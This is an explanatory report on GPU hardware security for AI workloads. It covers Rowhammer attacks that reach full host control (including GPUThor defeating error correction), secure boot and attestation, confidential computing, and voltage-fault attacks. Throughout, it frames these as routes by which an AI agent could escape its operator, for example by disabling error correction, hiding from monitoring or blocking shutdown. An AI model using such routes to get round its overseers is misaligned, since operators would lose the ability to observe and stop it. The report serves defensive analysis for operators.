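Memory chips have a built-in defence, called Target Row Refresh, that watches for rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers can fill its list with decoy rows.

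In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. They tested four banks (the separately addressed blocks of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000 and found eight flips, but found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

The attack produced eight bit flips, and a single flip in the right bit of a weight was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. The models stored their weights in a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶ (65,536), so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,554. The attack corrupted data but did not give the attacker control of the machine.

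In 2026, three teams working independently gained control by flipping bits in page tables. GDDRHammer altered entries in the bottom-level tables, and GeForge altered entries one level above, according to Хакер. In both attacks, the attacker's program ends up with a page-table entry that points to a location the driver did not set. If the program can make that entry point to another page table, it can write arbitrary entries, including ones with the location bits set to host memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge both needed the IOMMU to be off.

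GPUBreach (Lin et al.) found 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an A6000, nine of which could change a page number in a way useful to an attacker. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, but the attacking program then took control of the GPU's memory in under 20 seconds.

| Attack | Flips per bank, RTX A6000 | Error correction | IOMMU | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Off | Not involved | Ruined model accuracy |
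| GeForge | 2.2 | Off | Off | Full control of the host (on an RTX 3060) |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Off | Off | Read and write access to all host memory |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Off | On | Full control of the host |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Off for the count, on for the takeover | On | Full control of the host |

The counts in the table come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which takes its figures for earlier attacks from the original papers. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives 129 per bank for GDDRHammer. The difference from the table's figure is minor compared with the jump in the last row.

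GPUThor achieved this increase by concentrating its accesses on the rows that cause the damage. Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoy rows just as often. CPU attacks had long concentrated on the damaging rows, but GPUs merge repeated requests to the same row, which cancels the extra accesses. The Toronto team found a way around the merging and worked out how often the built-in defence acts. Their program opened the damaging rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

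They ran it for 24 hours on each of four banks on four workstation cards, with error correction off.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips | Takeover time with GPUHammer's method | Takeover time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
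| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

The figures per gigabyte are extrapolations from the four banks. The A5000's figure amounts to about one bit in 23,000. A double or triple flip here means two or three flips within the same 16 bytes of data. The four cards had 387 double flips and 2 triple flips in total.

The takeover times include the search for a usable bit flip. An operator who lets an agent run its own GPU programs on such a card with error correction off can no longer assume that a short job leaves too little time for an attack.

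### What error correction can and cannot repair

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level error correction, which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards it uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which is one reason people leave it off. Error correction stopped every GPU Rowhammer attack before GPUThor.

NVIDIA has not published its error-correction method. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they provoked that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data, using a code that corrects one wrong bit and detects two.

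A small textbook version, with four data bits and four check bits, shows how such a code works. Each bit has a label with an odd number of 1s: 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 for the data bits, and 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 for the check bits. When the memory controller reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The pattern of mismatches equals the combined labels of all the flipped bits, where two 1s in the same position cancel out.

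If the first data bit flips, the mismatch is 0111, which is that bit's label, so the controller flips the bit back. If the first two data bits flip, the mismatch is 0111 combined with 1011, which is 1100. This has an even number of 1s and matches no label, so the controller detects the error but cannot identify which bits to repair. If the first three data bits flip, the mismatch is 0001, which is the label of a check bit that did not flip. The controller flips that check bit, records a corrected error, and passes on data with three wrong bits.

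The same thing happens with 16 bytes of data. One flip is repairable, two raise an alarm, and three can pass as valid. In the triple flip that Lin and colleagues found with error correction on, the hardware reported a successful correction and flipped a fourth bit. (Strictly, a single check byte is slightly too short to catch every possible pair of flips in 16 bytes. Nine check bits would do it, so NVIDIA's real code may differ a little from the inferred one, or a few double flips may also get through.)

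### How GPUThor got past error correction

The 387 double flips and 2 triple flips came from tests with error correction off. Lin and colleagues could enable it only on the A6000, because their other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. With it enabled, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption on four of the A6000's banks. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported a takeover on all four cards with error correction on, but the paper by Lin and colleagues demonstrates this only on the A6000.

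Their attack used the silent corruption much as GPUBreach had used ordinary flips. The three flips and the false repair changed a page-table entry, no error alert stopped the program, and it took control of the host with the IOMMU on. This result depends on a single triple flip on one card, but the four banks were only about 1% of the card's 384, and the A5000 was considerably more vulnerable in the tests without error correction.

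The attack could also exploit double flips, because the GPU detects the error at once but the driver on the host takes up to about 10 milliseconds to stop everything running on the GPU. During that time, which can be more than ten million GPU clock cycles, the processor can't start new GPU work, but programs already running on the GPU continue, and the memory management unit keeps using the corrupted page table.

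The attacking program needed less than one millisecond. It had prepared the page tables so that the expected error would give it access to host memory, and it then altered the host kernel's record of the program's privileges. This change remained on the host after the driver stopped the GPU program. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

Unlike the silent route, this one required the IOMMU to be off, because 10 milliseconds was too short for the longer attack through the driver. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already knew where in memory the kernel kept the record, a location that earlier research had shown how to find. Preparing either attack took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes.

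An attacker can also easily disrupt a shared machine by causing uncorrectable errors. On these cards, one such error ends every program on the GPU and forces a reset. Lin and colleagues estimated that an attacker could keep a machine out of service 22.7% of the time, based on the A6000's measured rate of about one error an hour and a typical cloud repair time of 0.3 hours. For an operator worried about escape, this is the less alarming outcome, because the attacker's program stops too.

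After an uncorrectable error, the card retires the faulty row and uses a spare one. Each bank has eight spares. A ninth error flags the card as defective and eligible for replacement, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

### Which cards are affected

The cards that GPUThor broke are workstation models from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, released from 2020 onwards, and use GDDR6 memory. The largest data-centre GPUs instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips inside the GPU's package.

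Lin and colleagues ran GPUThor on 1 GB of memory in each of several other cards and saw no bit flips. These cards included the A10, which is also an Ampere card with GDDR6, newer cards with GDDR6, the RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, and the A30, a data-centre card with an older generation of HBM. They could not tell whether those memories resist Rowhammer or have a defence that a different access pattern would bypass.

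HBM chips can be vulnerable to Rowhammer. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) reports bit flips in six HBM2 chips on test boards, where the researchers could control the memory directly. A program on a GPU can access memory only through the GPU's caches and memory controllers, and no published attack appears to have flipped bits in a GPU's HBM that way.

The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which would reduce disruption to other customers. But they use the same general class of error correction, so Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would still get past it, if anyone managed to cause one. Newer memory types also have error correction inside the memory chips. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the Hopper and Blackwell cards that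 support this turn it on automatically.

MIG might help too, because it gives each partition its own memory controllers. Physically neighbouring rows should then belong to the same partition, so hammering in one partition should not disturb data in another. A program could still attack the page tables of its own partition, though, and the GPUBreach attack needed only its own page tables to start. *GPUBreach* does not cover MIG because the GPUs that support it mostly use HBM.

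### NVIDIA's advice and what it leaves to the operator

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, a few days before the GPUThor paper came out. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarised the advice for the people who run its machines. They are advised to turn on error correction wherever the GPU supports it, turn on the IOMMU and verify that it works, use data-centre products where they need more assurance, and reconsider which users share a GPU. NVIDIA no longer treats error correction alone as sufficient, and a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

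The experiments support using error correction and the IOMMU together. Error correction removes the tens of thousands of single flips that allow an attack in about a minute, and the IOMMU blocks the double-flip route to the host. The rare triple flip remains a risk, since it defeated both defenses on the A6000.

Both settings also have to stay on. Lin and colleagues noted in *GPUHammer* that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn off a GPU's error correction from inside their virtual machines. An agent with administrator rights in such a machine could presumably do the same before hammering. The operator can at least check the setting from outside the host's operating system, because the management controller can query the GPU directly, according to TechSpot.

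NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. A sudden rise in corrected errors would be a good sign of hammering, because single-bit flips are much more common than multi-bit flips. But Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. Retired rows reveal only the errors the hardware detected as uncorrectable. A triple flip that escapes detection is logged as a corrected error.

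More reliable defences would have to be in the hardware. Memory chips could count how often each row opens and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, and stronger error-correcting codes could fix several wrong bits at once. A GPU could also store a cryptographic check with each page table, so that the memory management unit would reject any entry changed since the driver wrote it. Researchers have designed and tested defences like these mainly for ordinary processors, and their overhead on a GPU, where programs depend on very fast memory, is still unknown.

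## Trust in firmware and trust in fixed hardware

Circuits in the GPU carry out error correction, but on NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, firmware turns those circuits on or off at start-up according to a stored setting. Confidential mode works the same way. An operator who relies on either feature also relies on the firmware, and needs some assurance that nobody has replaced it. NVIDIA provides this through secure boot, in which each start-up program checks the next one before running it.

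The checks use digital signatures. NVIDIA computes a hash of each program, a short number that changes if any bit of the program changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that NVIDIA signed exactly that program, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

### How an H100 starts

The first program in a chain of checks has to run unchecked. On the H100, that program is the boot ROM of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. Boot ROM is code built permanently into the chip, so it belongs with fixed hardware even though it is a program. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host.

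The boot ROM checks the FSP's own firmware, then runs it. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a Microchip controller that checks the same firmware, so a forged version would have to pass both checks. Gu and colleagues worked out much of this sequence by intercepting the driver's communication with the GPU, and took the order in which the processors start from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer.

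The next programs come from the host. NVIDIA ships the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) with its driver, which makes it easy to update. This firmware has two parts: a small loader called First Mutable Code, and the resource manager that runs the GPU from then on. They start in four steps:

1. The driver loads both programs into ordinary host memory and waits for the FSP to finish its own start-up.
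2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, its hash, a signature and a public key.
3. The FSP makes its own copy of the loader, checks the signature and starts the loader on the GSP.
4. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

A hostile host can stop the GPU from starting properly by withholding these programs, but if it alters them they fail the check. The FSP copies the loader before checking it. If it checked first, the host could swap in a different program before the copy was made. The public key in the message also comes from the driver, so a forger could send their own key with a matching signature. The FSP must therefore have some way of recognising NVIDIA's key, presumably a value stored in the chip, though the Linux kernel documentation does not describe one.

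The last processor to start is the Secure Processor, SEC2, which performs many of the tasks in confidential mode, such as checking signed commands and wiping memory that programs have finished with. Public accounts of its other jobs conflict. In NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 switches on confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but according to a talk at NVIDIA's conference, the FSP does both. The kernel documentation describes a start-up without SEC2 for both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell (its successor), but Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that lets SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell.

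In confidential mode, the driver inside the customer's virtual machine and the GSP also agree on a shared secret using the standard SPDM protocol. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which use different keys for each direction. Each copy-engine channel has a counter that advances with every encryption and is used in the next one. If the host records an encrypted message and resends it later, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects the message.

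The GPU also blocks the host from most of its control registers. The customer's software then requests proof that the GPU is genuine and in the expected state. If the proof is valid, the customer can mark the GPU as ready for work.

### What attestation proves

Attestation provides the proof. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each of its GPUs during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret fused into the chip with hashes of its firmware to produce an attestation key, so changing the firmware changes the key. The GPU then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

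The customer's verifier first follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root because an attacker might have altered the driver, which supplies part of the chain. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificates in the chain. The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that version.

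If everything matches, the customer knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU has loaded firmware that NVIDIA released, with settings that NVIDIA lists as acceptable. This assurance depends on NVIDIA, which issues the certificates, writes the firmware, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that attestation depends on the vendor's keys and does not show where the machine is.

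A matching hash doesn't show that the firmware is correct, because a program has the same hash before and after somebody finds a bug in it. A GPU with a known flaw can still pass the check until the vendor withdraws the old reference values or the customer stops accepting them. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 vulnerable processor platforms still had "trusted" status months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

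Attestation also does not show that the workload is harmless. The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, and a similar report from the host's processor covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. If an agent in that virtual machine later writes a new GPU program, both reports stay the same.

An attacker with physical access may also be able to steal attestation keys. According to SecurityWeek, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology did this in an attack called TEE.fail by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. The keys came from the confidential-computing systems of Intel and AMD processors, on which NVIDIA's version depends. An attacker who had them could run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs with none of the expected protection. Because a dishonest operator can install such a device but a workload can't,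 the attack matters most to people outside the data centre, such as a regulator who relies on attestation to know how others' machines are configured.

### Privilege levels and stored settings

Even firmware that passes its signature check does not get full control of the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation for Ampere and earlier GPUs describes three privilege levels for the small processors inside the chip. "Heavy secure" code can access almost everything, and the hardware checks its signature. "Light secure" code has fewer rights, and normally only heavy secure code can load it. "Non-secure" code has the fewest rights. On Ampere, the GSP's resource manager runs as light secure code, although it routinely manages the whole GPU.

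These levels protect some of the data that controls power. According to the Linux kernel documentation page *VBIOS*, heavy secure firmware sets aside a write-protected region of GPU memory, which only heavy secure code can access, and puts important power-management data there. (The VBIOS is the set of start-up programs and data stored on the GPU's own memory chip.) A workload that took over the host's operating system, as the GPUBreach attack did, could not simply overwrite this data, but it could still send the GSP any request the driver is allowed to send.

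On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP also manages configuration options that NVIDIA calls knobs, which can be changed without installing new firmware. They include error correction, confidential mode, the links between GPUs, and whether several virtual machines can share the GPU. Each knob has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which the GPU stores on its board and applies the next time it starts.

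A change to the confidential mode setting takes effect only after a reset, so it can't remove protection from a running job. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, turned the mode on and off through one of the control registers that the GPU exposes to the host. A setting made on the host before the workload starts therefore determines whether the operator can inspect the workload.

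Someone who briefly controlled the host might also be able to set the persistent value for error correction to "off". Nothing would change until the next reset, perhaps weeks later, when the GPU would start without a protection that the operator thought was on. No one has reported such an attack, and the kernel documentation does not specify who may write persistent values. An operator could guard against it by reading both the current and persistent values regularly and after every reset.

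### What the IBM and Ohio State team could see from outside

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University examined how well confidential mode shields an H100 from the host. They scanned a 16 MB register window in four-byte steps, which took about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned a value.

NVIDIA does not publish what these fields do. The host must need some of them to manage the GPU, but Gu and colleagues could not tell whether any of them reveals or controls something it shouldn't, and they called on NVIDIA to explain. The scan also can't distinguish a hidden register from an address with no register, because both return zero. It tested only reads, so it doesn't show whether the host can still write to any of the registers.

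The team then studied six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. All six pass through memory that the host can read, so the data needs encryption. On the route that carries the driver's commands to the GSP, NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each message but not its header or its place in the queue. The host can see when the driver sends a command and can sometimes infer the type of command from the message's length. It may also be able to make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands by altering the queue, though it can't change their contents.

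Memory wiping has a related weakness. The driver signs its commands to wipe memory, and SEC2 checks the signatures. But SEC2 can decrypt and not encrypt, so it sends an unprotected signal when the wipe is finished. In principle, a host that forged this signal could cause the driver to reuse memory that still held data.

Gu and colleagues could not assess the route that matters most for AI, which carries models, GPU programs and the commands that launch them. CUDA handles this route almost entirely in closed code, so they could only reason about what it ought to protect. They also couldn't observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2, or determine which processor produces the attestation report. They argue that the choice of processor doesn't affect security, because both candidates are inside the trusted boundary. That is true, but an operator who can't find out which firmware does a job can't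 list the trusted computing base for that job.

These weaknesses fall well short of a full break, and the team reported all of them to NVIDIA. The unencrypted headers are even slightly useful to an operator worried about the workload, because they show that the workload's driver is active. Building a monitoring system on them would be unwise, though, because NVIDIA may encrypt them, as Gu and colleagues recommended.

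### What changed with Blackwell

Even in confidential mode, the H100 encrypts neither the memory inside the GPU's package nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell adds encryption for both.

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs when NVLink encryption is on. Language models ran about 1% to 3% slower when the software was configured well, and 30% to 40% slower otherwise. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, because the GPUs exchange far more data than when running the models. Each launch of a GPU program took about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the command must pass through the encrypted channel to the GSP.

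On Blackwell, as on Hopper, data still passes between the host and the GPU through shared buffers. NVIDIA plans to replace this with direct access to the virtual machine's protected memory, which would reduce software encryption and the chance of leaving something unprotected by mistake. The first parts of the necessary support entered Linux in February 2026.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only performance and assumed the system was secure. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, so it is unclear how many of the weaknesses they found also exist on Blackwell.

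### Bugs that can be patched and flaws that cannot

NVIDIA can patch its firmware and regularly has to. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a misconfigured VBIOS on Hopper and Blackwell servers that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. An attacker would need only low privileges on the machine, but the attack is difficult and would likely result in a crash or loss of service. Its severity score is 4.2 out of 10. The flaw affects Hopper firmware up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell firmware up to version 1.2.0.

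An earlier VBIOS flaw is closer to an attack by a hostile workload. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail* (2025), a customer with ordinary access to a GPU in an eight-GPU Hopper server could write to settings that NVIDIA does not support and put the GPU in a bad state. In March 2026, GCVE (2026) published a flaw in a microcontroller on NVIDIA's B300 systems that might also allow tampering with data. GCVE classed the cause as internal or debug modes that override locks. Debug modes let engineers get past a chip's protections, so they are an obvious target for attackers too.

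The main advantage of firmware is that its maker can correct mistakes like these on machines already in use. Firmware can also apply complicated rules, such as different power limits for different customers, which would be costly to build into circuits and impossible to revise. But whoever holds the signing key decides what the firmware does. If somebody stole NVIDIA's key, every GPU that accepts the key would also accept firmware signed by the thief. NVIDIA itself could sign harmful firmware by mistake or under pressure from a government. Off-switches that depend on firmware would have the same weakness.

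Signing also doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version. The signature on a buggy release remains valid after the fix comes out, so the device needs a way to reject older versions. It usually uses a counter in protected storage that records the newest version so far and can only go up.

A workload can't rewrite fixed hardware, whatever privileges it gains. But a mistake in fixed hardware lasts as long as the chip. Owners of the workstation cards that GPUThor broke can turn on error correction and the IOMMU, but they can't repair the memory chips. A bug in a boot ROM would be worse, because every later check depends on the ROM. Designers therefore try to keep the fixed part small and leave the rest to firmware.

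### Two designs that draw the line differently

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, have no fixed starting point for trust. Each contains a microcontroller that schedules work and manages memory, and the host's kernel loads its firmware from an ordinary file. In *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that nothing verified this firmware, and they loaded a modified version that could write to memory the phone was supposed to protect. An attacker needs control of the kernel to do this, but the systems they broke were designed to protect data from a hostile kernel.

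Whatever component checks the firmware must itself be trusted. Lu and colleagues counted about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with about 5,000 in the small protected systems they attacked. Moving all of the firmware-related code inside the protected part would make the trusted code 13 times as large.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a way around this. The driver would still fetch the firmware but would have to pass the finished package to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor would check the maker's signature, reject any version not newer than the last one it accepted, write the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and lock that memory against changes. Because all of this would happen inside the monitor, the driver could not swap the file after the check.

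In tests, FAARM rejected every altered or outdated package, and checking a signature took 1.34 milliseconds. But Hasan simulated the entire system in software, without a Mali GPU, so the timing is weak evidence of how long the check would take on a real phone. The design also depends completely on the secure monitor. Hasan acknowledges that on chips without a hardware lock for the microcontroller's memory, a software lock can't fully prevent tampering while the device powers down and up again.

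Graphcore, a British maker of AI accelerators, worked with Microsoft on ITX, an experimental extension to its accelerator. ITX, described in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), puts the root of trust in a separate chip on the board. This chip's first program is stored in memory that the factory can write only once. When the chip first starts, the program generates a random secret that never leaves the chip, so even Graphcore doesn't know it.

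At every start, the program combines this secret with a hash of the next piece of firmware to produce keys. Altered firmware gets different keys and can't easily pass for the original. One identity key stays the same across versions, so that Graphcore can update the firmware without certifying every card again. Malicious firmware could use this stable key to falsely attest that the card is running a different version. It would need Graphcore's signature to run, so the risk matters mainly if someone steals or misuses the signing key. Moving more of the key generation into the write-once program could reduce the risk, but Vaswani and colleagues left this as an option because it would complicate code that nobody could later correct.

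ITX also uses circuits to make its isolation hard to undo. A write to one register puts the accelerator into trusted mode, in which one job has the entire accelerator to itself and the host can't access its configuration or memory. Only a reset ends this mode, and the reset wipes the keys and the memory. The additions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed standard training jobs by less than 5%. The prototype was open to physical attacks on the wiring between its chips, and it relied on the firmware of another microcontroller, which manages the accelerator's power.

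| Design | Where the checks begin | What the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mali in the MOLE attack | Nowhere; the kernel loads any firmware | An attack on a Mali GPU |
| Mali with FAARM | The processor's secure monitor and a stored public key | A software simulation |
| NVIDIA H100 | Boot ROM inside the GPU, plus an external controller on some boards | A commercial product, studied from outside |
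| Graphcore ITX | Write-once memory in a separate chip | An experimental chip on a development board |

Attestation covers more in ITX than on an H100. Graphcore's compiler plans every movement of data before a job starts, and the attestation report includes a hash of the job's description. A reader of the report can therefore check which program the accelerator will run, as well as which firmware. That check would suit an operator who wanted to approve jobs in advance. The report would not show how a model will behave, because the weights are data and an approved program can run a harmful model.

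### Hiding a workload and stopping it

Confidential mode hides registers and memory from the operator, and it also blocks some less obvious ways to observe a workload. On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tools stop tracing GPU programs in this mode and that precise GPU timers become unreliable. Confidential mode did not affect how much energy GPU work used, so an operator can still measure a GPU's power. Other readings were less dependable. After some tests, a GPU showed 100% utilisation, with lower throughput and higher power, until Asad and Grunseid rebooted the machine.

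As on NVIDIA's GPUs, the operator of an ITX machine can stop a workload it can't see. The host can request that a job end at any time, or force it to end with a hard reset. Vaswani and colleagues leave availability out of their guarantees, and *PAL*M* (2026), a research system for attesting properties of large generative models on H100s, also excludes denial of service, so these designs are not meant to keep a job running against the host's wishes. The reliability of the stop depends on the host and on the management controller, which has flaws of its own.

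Stopping a confidential workload also destroys the evidence of what it was doing. ITX wipes the accelerator's memory before the host regains access. On NVIDIA's GPUs, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the keys and clears the memory before the host can see it. This prevents a stopped AI system from leaving notes in GPU memory for its next run, but also prevents investigators from finding out what happened. Saved copies of an ITX job are encrypted, and the accelerator can recover the key only if everyone who supplied a key for the job agrees to resume it. A safety reviewer who supplied one of those keys could therefore block the restart of a suspicious training run. Vaswani and colleagues designed this requirement to protect data owners and don't discuss using it for safety review.

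One possible compromise is to inspect the workload with a monitoring program inside the customer's protected virtual machine, and to use attestation to show the operator that the program was there at launch. This works only as long as the workload can't disable the monitor, so an agent with administrator rights in the virtual machine would defeat it.

The conflict is milder when the company that built the model rents the machine. The company controls the virtual machine, so it can examine its own model while confidential mode keeps the cloud provider from stealing the weights. But the provider controls the power. If the company notices that an agent is misbehaving, and the agent has taken over the virtual machine, the shutdown request has to reach the provider by a route the agent doesn't control.

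## Faults and outages caused through power controls

The controls that let an operator limit or cut a workload's power also work for anyone else who gains access to them. Researchers have used them to cause calculation errors, steal keys from protected programs and destroy processors. They affected the power supply through energy-saving software, the management controller and, most recently, just by varying a GPU's workload.

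### Why a circuit miscalculates at low voltage

A chip's registers store new values on each tick of the clock. One register sends its value through logic, and the next register stores whatever has reached its input at the next tick. If the logic hasn't finished by then, the second register stores a stale value and the chip continues computing with the wrong number.

Logic slows down as the voltage falls. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation for the delay, t:

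t ∝ V / (V − Vₜ)^α

Here V is the supply voltage, Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, and α is a constant between 1 and 2. As V approaches Vₜ, the delay grows quickly.

Omidi and colleagues ran an RTX 3090 at 1,980 MHz and lowered its voltage from 1.031 V to 0.806 V. At that speed, the clock ticks every 505 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the registers need 45 picoseconds of each tick, 460 are left for the logic. If Vₜ is 0.35 V and α is 1.3, the formula gives a 32% longer delay on every logic path at the lower voltage. (The values for the registers, Vₜ and α are only illustrative.) A short path that took 300 picoseconds now takes 395, which is still in time. A long path that took 370 now takes 487, so its signal arrives 27 picoseconds late.

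Raising the clock speed has the same effect. At 1.031 V, the long path and the registers together need 415 picoseconds, so the path fails once the clock exceeds about 2.4 GHz.

Complicated operations tend to fail first when a processor's voltage is too low. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues lowered the voltage of Intel processors and could corrupt multiplications but not additions or shifts, probably because multiplication has longer circuit paths. Only a narrow range of voltages causes errors without crashing the machine, and some processors may adjust voltage in steps too coarse to land in that range.

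### Breaking isolation that has no logical flaw

Intel's SGX runs sensitive programs in enclaves, regions of memory that even the operating system can't read. The processor encrypts this memory and checks it for tampering. But an enclave shares its voltage supply with everything else on the processor, and the operating system could lower that voltage to save energy.

Murdock and colleagues briefly lowered the processor's voltage while an enclave was calculating. This caused an error inside the processor before the result reached memory, so the processor encrypted and protected a wrong number. The researchers never read or wrote the enclave's memory, and the rules that protected that memory worked as designed.

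A single faulty signature can reveal a secret key. Software that signs messages with the RSA method often splits the calculation in two, with one half for each of two secret prime numbers. The product of the primes, N, is public. If a fault spoils only one half, the signature is still correct with respect to the other prime, and anyone can use the faulty signature to find that prime. In a toy example with N = 55 and a public exponent of 3, the correct signature on the message 2 is 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault produces 29 instead, then 29³ − 2 = 24,387, and the largest number that divides both 24,387 and 55 is 11, one of the secret primes.

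*CLKSCREW* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) describes the first attack of this kind to run purely from software. The researchers raised the clock speed of a Nexus 6 phone and extracted encryption keys from TrustZone, the protected environment on Arm processors. They also made TrustZone accept a program they had signed themselves, by causing the processor to miscalculate while running a sound signature check. Tang and colleagues describe the cause as neither a hardware nor a software bug, because the energy controls worked as designed.

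Two teams independently extended the idea to Intel processors in 2019, with Plundervolt and V0LTpwn. *V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the attack needs no flaw in the victim's software. Even a program mathematically proven correct is vulnerable, because the proof assumes that the processor calculates correctly.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Boundary | Access needed | Response |
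|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLKSCREW, 2017 | Clock speed | TrustZone on an Arm phone | A malicious kernel driver | Arm advised chip makers to restrict the controls |
| Plundervolt and V0LTpwn, 2019 | Voltage | SGX on Intel processors | Root (administrator) privileges on the host | Intel issued updates that disable the voltage interface |
| Lightning, 2021 | Voltage or clock speed | Isolated customers on NVIDIA GPUs | Control of the hypervisor and GPU driver | Its discoverers proposed hardware limits |

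*Do Not Trust Power Management* (Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such attacks, found no public confirmation that phone-chip makers had followed Arm's advice. Intel's fix is easier to verify because SGX attestation now shows whether the voltage interface is off.

All of these attacks require high privileges. They would gain an attacker little on an ordinary computer, where someone with root privileges already controls the machine, but they matter where a protection is supposed to hold even against the operating system. A workload confined to an ordinary user account or a properly configured virtual machine could not have carried them out, but one that took over the host, as in the *GPUBreach* attack, would have the access they require.

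### Faults on GPUs

According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), "overdrive" was the first attack to cause faults in a GPU without physical access. The attacker used the host to set voltages and clock speeds outside the GPU's specification, which caused errors at random points in a program.

*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found that random errors lowered the accuracy of four image-recognition models by only 1.9% to 6.8%. The team therefore searched each model for the calculations where a flipped bit would do the most damage, and timed up to ten faults to hit them. Average accuracy fell from over 97% to 31% when the team chose the faults for each image, and to 37% when it used the same faults for every image.

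The attacker in *Lightning* resembles the one that confidential computing is meant to stop, but Qiu and colleagues tested the attack only on three consumer GPUs, using small models and software containers instead of full virtual machines. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs keep some power-management data where only highly privileged firmware can change it, but the experiments don't show whether this protection would stop the attack.

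Omidi and colleagues more recently tested an RTX 3090, with mildly reassuring results. They repeated a multiplication a billion times at the card's lowest stable voltage. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the part of each number that holds its fine detail, and a trained model was almost as accurate as at normal voltage. They were not attempting an attack, and image classifiers they trained at the low voltage became harder to fool. An attacker would need to drop the voltage briefly below the stable level at the right moment.

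A workload trying to escape might gain more by causing faults in the GPU's security processors, which check signatures and hold keys, than by corrupting another customer's results. On AMD's server processors, researchers with physical access disturbed the voltage of the separate security processor and got it to run their own firmware. Nobody in these studies tried to do the same to a GPU's security processor from software.

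### The management controller as a second route

Murdock and colleagues warned that Intel's fix closed one route to the voltage supply and that others might exist. Chen and Oswald's *PMFault* (2023) found another route through the management controller.

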